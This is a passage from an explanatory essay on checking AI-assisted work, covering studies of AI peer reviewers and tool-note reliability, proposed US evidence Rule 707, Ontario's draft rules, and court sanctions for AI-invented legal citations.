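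The manager could also ask a second AI system to review the whole memo. Scientific conferences have tried AI reviews on a large scale. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey from a 2026 conference in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including the detection of technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

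Baumann and colleagues are more worried about how similar AI reviews are. In their experiments, scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also reused questions across papers. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A reviewer that asks every author the same questions can look thorough without finding anything specific to the document.

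Fluent writing can also sway an AI reviewer. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, without human involvement, the papers' scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points, which they attribute to style rather than better science. An AI reviewer might therefore be most lenient towards the well-written but unsupported memo it is supposed to catch.

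AI reviewers can be generally lenient. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine openly available models by having them score full papers out of ten. The models gave average scores of 7.6 to 9.0, three to five points above human scores, and reported high confidence throughout. They were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on the papers that people rated lowest, but by only about one point or less on those rated highest. A program that gave every paper an eight would produce the same pattern, so the closer match on highly rated papers is not evidence of skill. These models are older and smaller than today's leading systems, so the size of the gap may have changed.

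Models that learned from similar text may also share errors, and the counts Do Rosario and Atef published let us estimate how often their two systems were wrong on the same claims. Of the 495 claims, Jev was wrong on 100, Astra on 107, and both on 66. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 22. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels or claims that nobody could judge with confidence. Even so, checking one system's answers against the other's would remove far fewer errors than it would if their errors were unrelated.

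For the same reason, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *L-MARS* (2025), a study of legal research software, two models from different companies mostly agreed on whether sources supported claims (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But when people checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts, the result fell below the standard the researchers had set in advance. Hobbs and Hinson combined models from three providers and scored 80.0% on a sample of claims. The strictest of the three scored 79.6% alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

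### When an AI reviewer trusts another tool

AI reviewers increasingly work with notes from other software, and those notes can mislead them. In October 2026, Liu and Gao reported how language models treated notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were *false assurances* that a missing safety check was present, and others were *false alarms* that an existing check was missing. A model could refute both kinds by reading the code.

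False assurances did much more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions when its notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances, and two other models lost 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it directly to check each note, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so it could usually find the error in a false assurance but often didn't check for one unless asked.

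The researchers then tried several remedies. The table gives the change in accuracy when the notes contained false assurances. They tested the remedies on different sets of functions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, which could be chance |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | +18 points at first, but +8 on new functions, which could be chance |
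| Print the line of code that a note refers to | No effect |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points, which could be chance |
| Check each note in a separate step and show which ones failed | +12 points for one model, +6 for another (the second could be chance) |

Removing all assurances did not solve the problem, because the model then missed more flaws in cases where the assurances would have been true. Separate checking has the best support, though it doubles the number of calls to the model. The rewording did not repeat its first result, which suggests that a prompt adjusted until it works on a few familiar documents may fail on others.

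The study looked at code, but a memo can contain assurances too. If the official had written "staffing levels were reviewed and are adequate", an AI reviewer might have accepted the sentence and looked for problems elsewhere. The manager would do better to copy just that sentence into a new chat, attach the staffing records, and ask whether the records support it.

### What a provenance log can prove

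A provenance log makes any of these checks easier. It can store each prompt, reply, document and edit with a timestamp. W3C PROV, a web standard for such records, describes things (such as a file), activities (such as writing a draft) and the people or programs responsible. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that such a log may show what an AI agent did without showing which source supports which claim. For example, the official's log might record that she uploaded the attendance file at 9:05 and received a memo at 10:20. A reader could easily assume that everything in the memo came from the file.

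*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes linking every key claim to specific evidence and recording how the evidence supports it. In the clinic memo, the claim about the hospital would lead back to the second exchange, where the assistant wrote "probably" and cited nothing. The GauntletScore system similarly stores every answer from its models so that a reviewer can trace how it reached a verdict. This record makes wrong verdicts easier to investigate but doesn't prevent them, and the system's balanced accuracy is about 80%.

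A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a log entry since signing, but the entry may have been false from the start. A log also can't show that it is complete. If the official tested her idea in another company's assistant or discussed it over lunch, the authority's log would contain neither conversation. The log can record that she opened a document, but not that she read or understood it. The model's written reasoning, if logged, is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer.

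The log is also only as trustworthy as the organisation that keeps it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service. He adds that this readiness depends on the operator's cooperation. An authority that wanted to hide how it reached a decision could switch off logging for that conversation.

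The manager would not learn about the missing doctor even from an accurate and complete log, because neither the official nor the assistant opened the personnel file.

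## Can rules of admissibility keep unreliable AI output out of a decision?

An *admissibility standard* sets conditions that evidence must meet before a decision-maker may consider it. The person who offers the evidence has to show that it meets them. If she can't, the evidence stays out, even if nobody has found a mistake in it. By contrast, when a manager, a program or a second model checks the clinic memo for faults, the memo goes forward unless the check finds one.

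The two approaches differ when nobody knows the answer to a question. Suppose a board member asks where the clinic's patients went, and no one in the room can say. In an ordinary review, the missing answer helps the memo because no one has refuted it, but under an admissibility standard it counts against the memo because the official has not supported it.

Courts have long used such standards. In a US jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear, and the jurors reach the verdict. If the judge excludes a fluent but baseless opinion, the jurors don't have to resist it.

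### Rule 702 and the gap beside it

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified expert may give an opinion in a US federal court only if the opinion will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The side that calls the expert must persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets these conditions. Lawyers call the hearing on this question a Daubert hearing, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision.

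In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, explains why the standard of proof was added to the text of Rule 702 in 2023. Many courts had treated the rule's conditions as questions of weight, which the jury settles after hearing the evidence. The standard for authenticity is lower, since the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that an item is what the party says it is. If a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a program's method is reliable, she must exclude the opinion under Rule 702, but she could admit it under the lower standard if reasonable jurors might disagree with her.

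AI output can reach a jury without passing Rule 702. If an expert relies on a facial recognition program, the judge examines that reliance. But a party could call the employee who, in Furman's phrase, "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the program works. Or it could file the printout with a Rule 902(13) certificate, which establishes that the computer produced the output but not that the output is correct. Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either case. In civil suits, a party with an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

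### Rule 707, from publication to postponement

Furman's committee drafted a new rule rather than amend Rule 702, which it had just revised and which applies to experts of every kind. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft, Rule 707, appeared that August. It required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four conditions if the same content would fall under Rule 702 when given as testimony by a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The committee's example of covered evidence was an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, which concluded that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

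The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the term could subject location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, to a standard meant for experts.

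In May 2026 the committee considered a redraft that replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exemption for simple instruments. It had five parts:

- The party offering the output must establish the four conditions, which the redraft spells out instead of referring to Rule 702.
- That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof.
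- The other side must receive reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.
- The rule does not apply to facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. One example in the committee's discussion was a distance from Google Maps.
- Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

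The second part had divided the commenters most sharply, and the committee had three versions in front of it.

| Version | To have the output admitted | When the jury hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Published in August 2025 | Meet the four conditions | No expert required |
| Redraft, version one | An expert must establish reliability | No expert required |
| Redraft, version two | An expert ordinarily, other proof in exceptional circumstances | No expert required |
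| Redraft, version three | An expert must establish reliability | An expert must testify |

Members preferred version two. Version three would have let the jury watch a person being cross-examined, but it would also have made the new rule almost pointless, since Rule 702 already applies whenever an expert testifies. Under version two, the jury could still receive an AI system's conclusion with nobody to question about it. The draft note to judges describes this as a concern and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. This warning is general, like the note that failed to stop many students from accepting flawed suggestions.

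Instead of sending the redraft out for comment, the committee chose to hear from technologists and litigators first, at its autumn meeting, and to consider the rule together with a separate draft on deepfakes. At that meeting, in Boston on 15 October, panelists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported for Law360 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project because of the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee that oversees all the federal rules next meets on 5 January 2027 (PolicyRisk, *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*).

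Even if the project survives, it will be slow. At the May meeting, Furman pointed out that if the committee published the deepfake rule that summer, it could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, a rule published in 2027 could not take effect until December 2029. By then, the systems that the panelists could not define will have changed several times.

### Is the rule necessary, and would it help?

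The Justice Department told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707. In its view, litigants are not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. The American Bar Association also opposes the rule and calls it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

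Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the same meeting that this evidence is already coming into criminal cases. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of a phone. A plain copy may need no expert. But if an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns and infers who was close to whom, it does work that an analyst would otherwise do and have to defend in court. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge today could admit such an inference through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

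Both sides have an interest here, since prosecutors often offer this kind of evidence and defenders have to answer it. Neither side estimated how often an officer reads out a program's conclusion. The committee's only commissioned survey didn't measure that either. It asked judges about deepfakes, and 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Owens's side has the better of the narrower argument, though, because Rule 611 allows a judge to ask for an expert but doesn't require her to, so she can close the gap only if she notices it.

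The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects that the published text would let in more unreliable testimony, because lawyers would take a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert as permission to try. Whether it would do so depends on what judges do now. A judge who already insists on an expert might relax that requirement once a rule described another route, while a judge who checks only that the printout is authentic would have to become stricter. The redraft answers part of the objection by making an expert the norm. According to its note, the conditions will "ordinarily be impossible to meet" without one.

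In January testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness objected that the conditions in Rule 702 use the vocabulary of human experts, and said the committee should write standards for machines. The committee's reply is that under a separate standard for AI output, the same output would face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* reaches a similar position, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and so should have to be as reliable.

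The draft note adapts the conditions to machines. Under it, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether someone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although an expert can overcome this by showing how the developers trained the system and that its error rate is low.

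That last concession depends on the circumstances being similar. Claim-checking programs, for instance, score far better on some collections of texts than on others, so a party that could choose the test could make the same program look excellent or nearly useless. Someone can measure how often a facial recognition program is wrong because it does one job, but a general assistant has no single error rate because it does jobs as different as explaining falling attendance and drafting a lease.

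### The hearsay alternative

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap with a different rule. Witnesses generally cannot tell a court what another person told them, if the point is to prove that what the person said is true. That is hearsay, and judges exclude it unless it fits one of many exceptions. As things stand, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. Bellin's article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. The officer's testimony would then stay out by default, and the exceptions would decide which AI statements come in. (Bellin writes that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment. In fact the committee postponed it.)

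Hearsay law is attractive because judges apply it every day and could use it to stop the officer without a hearing on training data. Furman's committee had set hearsay aside because the remedy for it is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection is weaker than it sounds, since hearsay law also has to handle statements by people who are dead or missing and can't be questioned either.

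The exceptions look like the harder problem. Several of them assume that people tend to tell the truth in certain situations, such as when they blurt something out in shock or admit something that damages their own interests. A language model has no such interests. The exception for routine business records might carry over better, at least for systems that log the same measurement in the same way thousands of times. But to decide whether an AI system is of that kind, a judge would have to ask how it works and how often it errs, which are the questions in Rule 702.

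### Ontario's proposal

Ontario has moved further than the US federal courts, at least for civil cases. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent proposed rules to the province's Attorney General for approval. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the rules, describes the four proposals on which the subcommittee consulted lawyers in 2025: a definition of AI, requirements for parties who offer AI-generated evidence, a procedure for challenging the authenticity of AI-generated or AI-altered evidence, and a procedure for AI output in expert reports.

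A party that discloses its use of AI may have to identify the system, explain how the developers trained it, hand over the inputs and prompts, and provide other evidence that the output is valid. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, which is often privileged. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, says that judges will not force a party to disclose its prompts but may refuse to admit the evidence without them. This rightly puts the burden on the party to choose between keeping its prompts secret and using the evidence, so the judge doesn't have to guess what the prompts contained.

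Ontario's more important provision covers parties that don't disclose their use of AI. If a challenge reveals it, the evidence is presumptively inadmissible, and the party can have it admitted only by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that its value as proof exceeds its prejudicial effect. The US drafts have no such presumption, and National Law Review's account of Rule 707 notes criticism that the rule would apply only where a party admits that its evidence came from AI. A party can benefit from concealing its AI use under a rule like that. Ontario's presumption makes concealment riskier, although someone still has to discover the AI use first.

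The disagreements resemble the American ones. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that existing rules, case law and statutes cover AI evidence. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025) fully supports dedicated rules. In November 2026 the final wording was still confidential, but Lauwers had advised judges to use the drafts as a practical guide in the meantime. The drafts may therefore influence rulings before anyone outside the committee can criticise the text.

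### What courts have excluded without a new rule

Court decisions give some support to the argument that existing rules are enough. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute decided in October 2024, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He could not recall what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court ran a similar calculation in Copilot on three of its own computers and got three slightly different figures. The court refused to accept the AI calculations without evidence that the tool was reliable, and ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence in advance so that the court can hold a hearing on it.

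In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert declaration about the dangers of deepfakes from *Kohls v. Ellison*. A Stanford professor had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist. The judge held that the false citations had destroyed the declaration's credibility, and she refused to let the state file a corrected version. She did not object to the use of AI as such.

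Both courts reacted to faults that were easy to demonstrate by searching for an article or asking an expert what he had typed. The experiment in *Weber* is a variant of the test behind semantic entropy, and both would miss an error that appeared in every answer. In neither case did a judge exclude an AI-assisted opinion that drew a bad inference from real sources. Rule 702 permits such an exclusion because its fourth condition is about inference, but the judge would need an opponent able to explain what was wrong.

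Default exclusion is also easy to abuse if a party can trigger it just by mentioning AI. *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (Blakes, 2026) describes *R. v. Flett*, a Canadian case in which the accused wanted the court to exclude Snapchat videos of someone waving a handgun unless the prosecution proved them real and unaltered. The court answered that this merely raised the "spectre of AI" and noted testimony that the videos matched how the accused looked when arrested. To address this problem, the US draft on deepfakes requires the challenger to first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. The other side has to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic only after the challenger has done this.

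### Sourcing rules for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have a standard for written analysis, so their practice is closer to the clinic memo than a trial is. The US Director of National Intelligence set out this standard in two directives issued in 2015. Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires citations for the reporting behind an analytic product and encourages a short statement of how strong the sources are and which matter most to the conclusions.

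Directive 203 also defines words for probability. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. An analyst who wrote in one draft that patients had *probably* moved to the hospital, and in the next that they *had* moved, would have gone from a probability of at most 80% to a statement of fact. A reviewer who knows the scale can ask which new report justified the change, and in the clinic conversation there was no new report.

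The requirement to separate information from assumptions fits the memo even better. The attendance totals are information, but the move to the hospital is an assumption, and the directive would have required the official to label it as one. She would also have had to discuss at least one other explanation, which might have led her to the staffing records.

But these directives work differently from an evidence rule. The analyst has no opponent with a reason to attack the product, and the people who apply the standards work in the same organisation, often to the same deadline. The standards also predate chatbots. A language model can easily produce the source summary, the paragraph on alternatives and the words such as "likely" that they prescribe, without any of the thinking these are meant to record.

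### The clinic memo under the four conditions

Suppose the health authority's board applied the four conditions from Rule 702 to the claim that patients have moved to the new hospital.

| Condition | What the official can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It helps the board decide | The reason for the fall in visits bears directly on closure | Met |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | Two years of attendance totals, with nothing on where patients went | Not met |
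| It comes from reliable principles and methods | No evidence of how often the assistant explains such a fall correctly | Not met |
| It applies those methods reliably to this case | The assistant offered one cause, and nobody tested it against another | Not met |

The claim fails at the second row because the data don't exist. The board only has to ask for the data to find this out, without knowing anything about the missing doctor, whereas the manager had to think of a rival explanation and then make a phone call.

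Like the manager, the board should judge each claim in the memo separately. If it judged the memo as a whole, it would have to reject the sound attendance figure along with the guess, or accept the guess because the figure is sound.

The rule may help most before the meeting, because if the official knows that the board will exclude any explanation without data, she has a reason to look for data. She might ask the hospital how many of its new patients live near the clinic, or ask the clinic how many appointments it offered each month. The second question would uncover the real cause, and she is far better placed to ask it than a board member with twelve items on the agenda.

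Excluding the explanation could leave the board without a true and relevant fact, if the patients really did move but the hospital needs six months to produce the figures. Exclusion also doesn't settle what happens to the clinic. Courts have rules about which side loses when evidence is missing, and a board would need one too, for instance that the clinic stays open until someone establishes why attendance fell. Without such a rule, members could formally disregard the hospital theory and still vote for closure with it in mind.

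### Where the standard runs out

AI is hard to define, but the redraft depends on the definition less than the October discussion suggests. What the rule covers depends largely on the other half of the redraft's first sentence, which limits it to content that would need an expert if a person testified to it. That test excludes a copy of a phone's data but covers an inference about who the owner's accomplices were, even when one product supplies both. It still covers some familiar technology, such as software that calculates a phone's location, because a person who did that calculation would be an expert. The exemption for well-established facts is supposed to exclude such cases. The Justice Department objects that judges will disagree about what counts as well established, and they probably will for some years.

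A court rule on AI has to define AI, but a board can avoid this by applying the four conditions to every important explanation in a paper, whoever or whatever produced it. A colleague's hunch about the hospital needs evidence just as much as the assistant's does.

This would also help with output that a person restates as her own view, which no AI rule handles well. The expert in *Weber* knew he had used Copilot and could disclose it. By the tenth exchange, the official may sincerely believe that she worked out the hospital explanation herself, especially if she already half suspected it. Under a rule requiring her to disclose AI-generated conclusions, she could leave this one out in good faith. Bellin's proposal has the same weakness. It would stop her from telling a court what the assistant said, but not from saying that patients moved to the hospital, unless someone asked how she knew.

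Expert evidence is expensive, and version two of the redraft would require more of it. National Law Review's account of the comments reports a fear of an "uneven playing field" between litigants with money and those without. The opponent of an AI system's output may also have to pay for an expert to attack it. Many of the best forensic tools are also proprietary, and their makers are reluctant to disclose training data and error rates. A judge could exclude such a tool's output for that reason, consistent with the burden of proof, but a poor defendant might then lose access to a tool that would have helped him. Independent validation studies would ease the problem because many parties could use the same study, and this is a good reason to keep the redraft's exception for other proof.

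Courts cannot always detect or investigate unreliable AI output. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, another case Blakes describes, a California court noticed that people's lips moved out of time with their words in the plaintiffs' videos. It found that someone had altered evidence with AI and dismissed the case. The court also had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and technical expertise to investigate them. The defects in the videos were visible, and the case had the judge's full attention. A flawed inference in a damages report can look sound, with no visible defect to alert a judge.

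For most decisions, nobody screens the material before the decision-maker sees it. A manager who reads a memo and approves it acts as both judge and jury, and he can't un-read the sentence about the hospital after deciding that it is inadmissible. An organisation can come closer to the court's arrangement by having one person check the four conditions and strike out whatever fails before the decision-makers receive the paper. That takes staff and delays every paper, so it makes sense for major decisions, such as closing a clinic, but not for routine ones, such as reordering stationery.

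## Do signed certifications and penalties make people verify?

Few papers will pass through a separate screener. For the rest, an organisation can ask the author to sign a statement that she has checked the contents, and penalise her if the statement is false. Once she has signed, she can't later say she thought a colleague had checked, and the possible penalty gives her a reason to check before anyone relies on her work. US courts used such a system for lawyers long before chatbots, and since 2023 they have applied it to filings that cite cases an AI system made up.

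### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court vouches for it. Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*, quotes the list of what she certifies:

- She has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law supports her legal arguments, or she has a serious argument for changing the law.
- Her factual claims have evidence behind them, or she has specifically identified them as likely to have it after further investigation.
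- Her denials of the other side's claims fit the evidence, or she has identified them as resting on belief or a lack of information.

The lawyer certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so she can be wrong without breaking the rule. The list of what she certifies doesn't mention AI or citations, but in *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on, because a fake opinion is not existing law.

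The third item on the list would have caught the guess in the clinic memo. The official could have certified the fall in visits as a fact, but the move to the hospital only as something that further investigation would probably confirm. That would have restored the "probably" that the assistant's summary dropped.

A judge who suspects that a lawyer has broken Rule 11 orders her to explain herself before deciding on a penalty. The penalty must be no greater than needed to deter her and others in her position from repeating the violation, and the judge may impose none. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, the judge found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing a case that AI had invented, but imposed no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that the lawyer had admitted using AI without checking and had withdrawn the citation, and that another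 judge had already warned him.

### What individual judges have added

Many judges have also issued their own orders on AI. Mondaq (2026) counts 797 court orders on the use of AI in filings. The National Law Review sorts the orders from New York County judges into three groups.

| Kind of order | What the lawyer must do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Not use AI for a stated purpose (one judge bans it in virtual hearings, even for taking notes) | Breaches are hard to detect |
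| Disclosure | Say whether she used AI, name the tool and identify the passages | She can disclose a passage without checking it |
| Certification of review | Affirm that she used no AI, or that she reviewed its output for accuracy and approved it | "Reviewed" can mean a quick read |

Certification is the most common of the three and the only one that requires any checking, but a lawyer can satisfy many certification orders with a sentence that doesn't state what she looked up.

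Other courts have avoided special AI orders. Judges in the Alexandria division of Virginia's eastern federal district plan to issue none, but one has warned that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026). In June 2026, Florida replaced its local AI orders with one statewide rule. Anyone who signs a filing there now certifies that its legal authorities exist and are cited accurately, whether or not the signer used AI, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Of Florida Creates Statewide Standard For Artificial Intelligence Certification*.

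### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued Affable Avenue and many other sellers over its trademarks. In June 2025, Affable's lawyer filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant noticed within days and emailed him a list of the errors. Affable's lawyer replied by asking the other lawyer to "run" his corrected draft, apparently meaning to check its citations.

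In *Opinion and Order*, issued on 5 February 2026, Judge Failla describes what she learned when she questioned the lawyer under oath. He had given up his subscription to a commercial legal database and found cases through Google and a cheaper research tool with AI features. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research tool, a citation-checking program and then AI again. He never checked the citations himself. He could have used the databases at a bar association library, but he said he didn't have time.

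He suggested that the AI reviews had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe him, but she pointed out that even if his account were true, he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. The three AI reviews were no substitute for a review by a person, and they may have made him feel that the work was done.

Failla might have fined him for the brief alone. When she ordered him to explain it, he sent a response that appeared to be AI-written, in which he compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and quoted a sentence that does not appear in the earlier ruling he cited for it. Before the hearing he filed another brief, which cited another non-existent case. After the other lawyer reported that one too, he assured Failla in *Response to Letter Regarding My Reply Brief* (2025) that he "took great pains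 to ensure the accuracy of all citations".

In that court, a judge who raises sanctions on her own initiative must find subjective bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Bad faith includes conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is very probably true and choosing not to find out, so Failla did not need to find that he knew each case was fake. She found that he knew how likely AI was to produce false citations when used the way he used it, and she had warned him before the second and third filings.

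Courts weigh five factors before ending a party's defence: bad faith, harm to others in the case, whether the misconduct is part of a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected it, and whether he is likely to repeat it. She found that all five counted against Affable's lawyer and entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its arguments. On 9 October 2026 she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him. That sum reflects a 10% cut in the fees, mainly because the sanctioned lawyer works alone and has limited means, according to The National Law Review (2026).

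The heaviest penalty therefore fell on the client, who had not written the brief. The law treats a client as bound by what its lawyer does, but Affable could hardly have looked up 60 cases to see whether its lawyer had read them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) excerpts *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, in which the judge believed a client who said her lawyer had never told her about his AI errors. The judge also faulted the lawyer's firm, which paid for the AI and encouraged its use but could not explain how it enforced any AI policy. Penalising a firm makes more sense than penalising a client, because a firm can change how all its lawyers work.

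### How large would a penalty have to be?

Suppose that checking a brief costs a lawyer *c*, that an unchecked brief contains an invented citation with probability *p*, that someone catches it with probability *d*, and that being caught costs her *F*. If she cares only about money, she will check when

*c* < *pdF*.

The court in *Flycatcher* accepted $575 an hour as a reasonable rate, so three hours of checking costs $1,725. If *p* is 10% and *d* is 50%, checking saves money only if the penalty exceeds $34,500. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, found individual fines of $250 to $7,500 in federal cases of this kind. These probabilities are invented, and most lawyers also care about their clients, their reputation and their licence. Still, the calculation shows why a small fine may not change the habits of someone who thinks the risk is low.

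Raising *p* to 90% lowers the necessary penalty to about $3,800, so the penalty needed depends heavily on a lawyer's own estimate of the risk. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first federal case about AI-invented citations, the lawyers had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. For them *p* was zero, so no fine could have made them check. Experience may not correct such an estimate quickly, since wrong answers did little to reduce the confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants.

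Lawyers also can't easily predict *F*, because courts differ so much.

| Case | What was false | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mercante v. Tarzia* | One invented case | No sanction |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* | Invented citations in two briefs | $2,500 |
| *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn* | Four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings | $3,500 and referral to the state bar |
| *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* | 23 invented authorities in five filings | $5,000 |
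| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | Invented cases or quotations in three filings | Default judgment and $38,877.59 |

A lawyer's conduct after being caught seems to matter more than the number of fake authorities. The court in *LeTennier* considered whether the lawyer had continued after notice and whether he had made corrections, as well as how many authorities were fake. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors early, whereas punishing every error harshly would encourage them to hide errors.

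### What the rising counts show

Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases Database listed 1,870 cases worldwide on 11 August 2026, according to Mondaq. Six weeks later, The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) reported more than 2,046 recorded instances, 1,397 of them in the United States, without giving a source for the count.

The growing number of cases can't establish that Rule 11 does not deter lawyers well enough, though Rodriguez takes it as a sign of that. Penalties are supposed to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented material. But the number of cases also depends on how many filings people prepare with AI and what share of the inventions somebody notices and records, and both have been rising. LaRowe (2026), in *Texas Supreme Court Weighs New Rules To Tackle AI Misuse*, reports a state bar survey in which AI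 use among Texas lawyers had more than doubled since 2024. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know what to look for.

If AI-assisted filings doubled and the share of invented material that people caught rose by half, recorded cases would triple even if lawyers were as careless as before. If recorded cases only doubled under the same conditions, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented material would have fallen by a third. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The database also includes people who represent themselves and have no law licence to lose.

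The same gap prevents anyone from showing that penalties work. Individual cases prove only that penalties sometimes fail. In the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York, filings with invented citations continued after a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and an order restricting further motions. The court eventually awarded $85,056 in fees and costs, as Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes. But lawyers who paid one fine and checked everything afterwards don't appear in a second ruling. A better test would draw a random sample of filings from before and after a court changed its rule, check every citation, and compare the results with those from courts that had changed nothing.

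### The argument over a new certification

In May 2026, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed adding a fifth certification to Rule 11, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She hoped it would make further orders on AI by individual judges unnecessary. A lawyer who practises in several courts now has to keep track of different AI requirements in each.

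Supporters also think a specific duty is easier to follow than a general one. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) argues that naming the checks lets lawyers build them into their work, though it concedes the effect is unproven. The student experiment by Tao and colleagues offers some indirect support, because having to defend each decision had more effect than a general warning.

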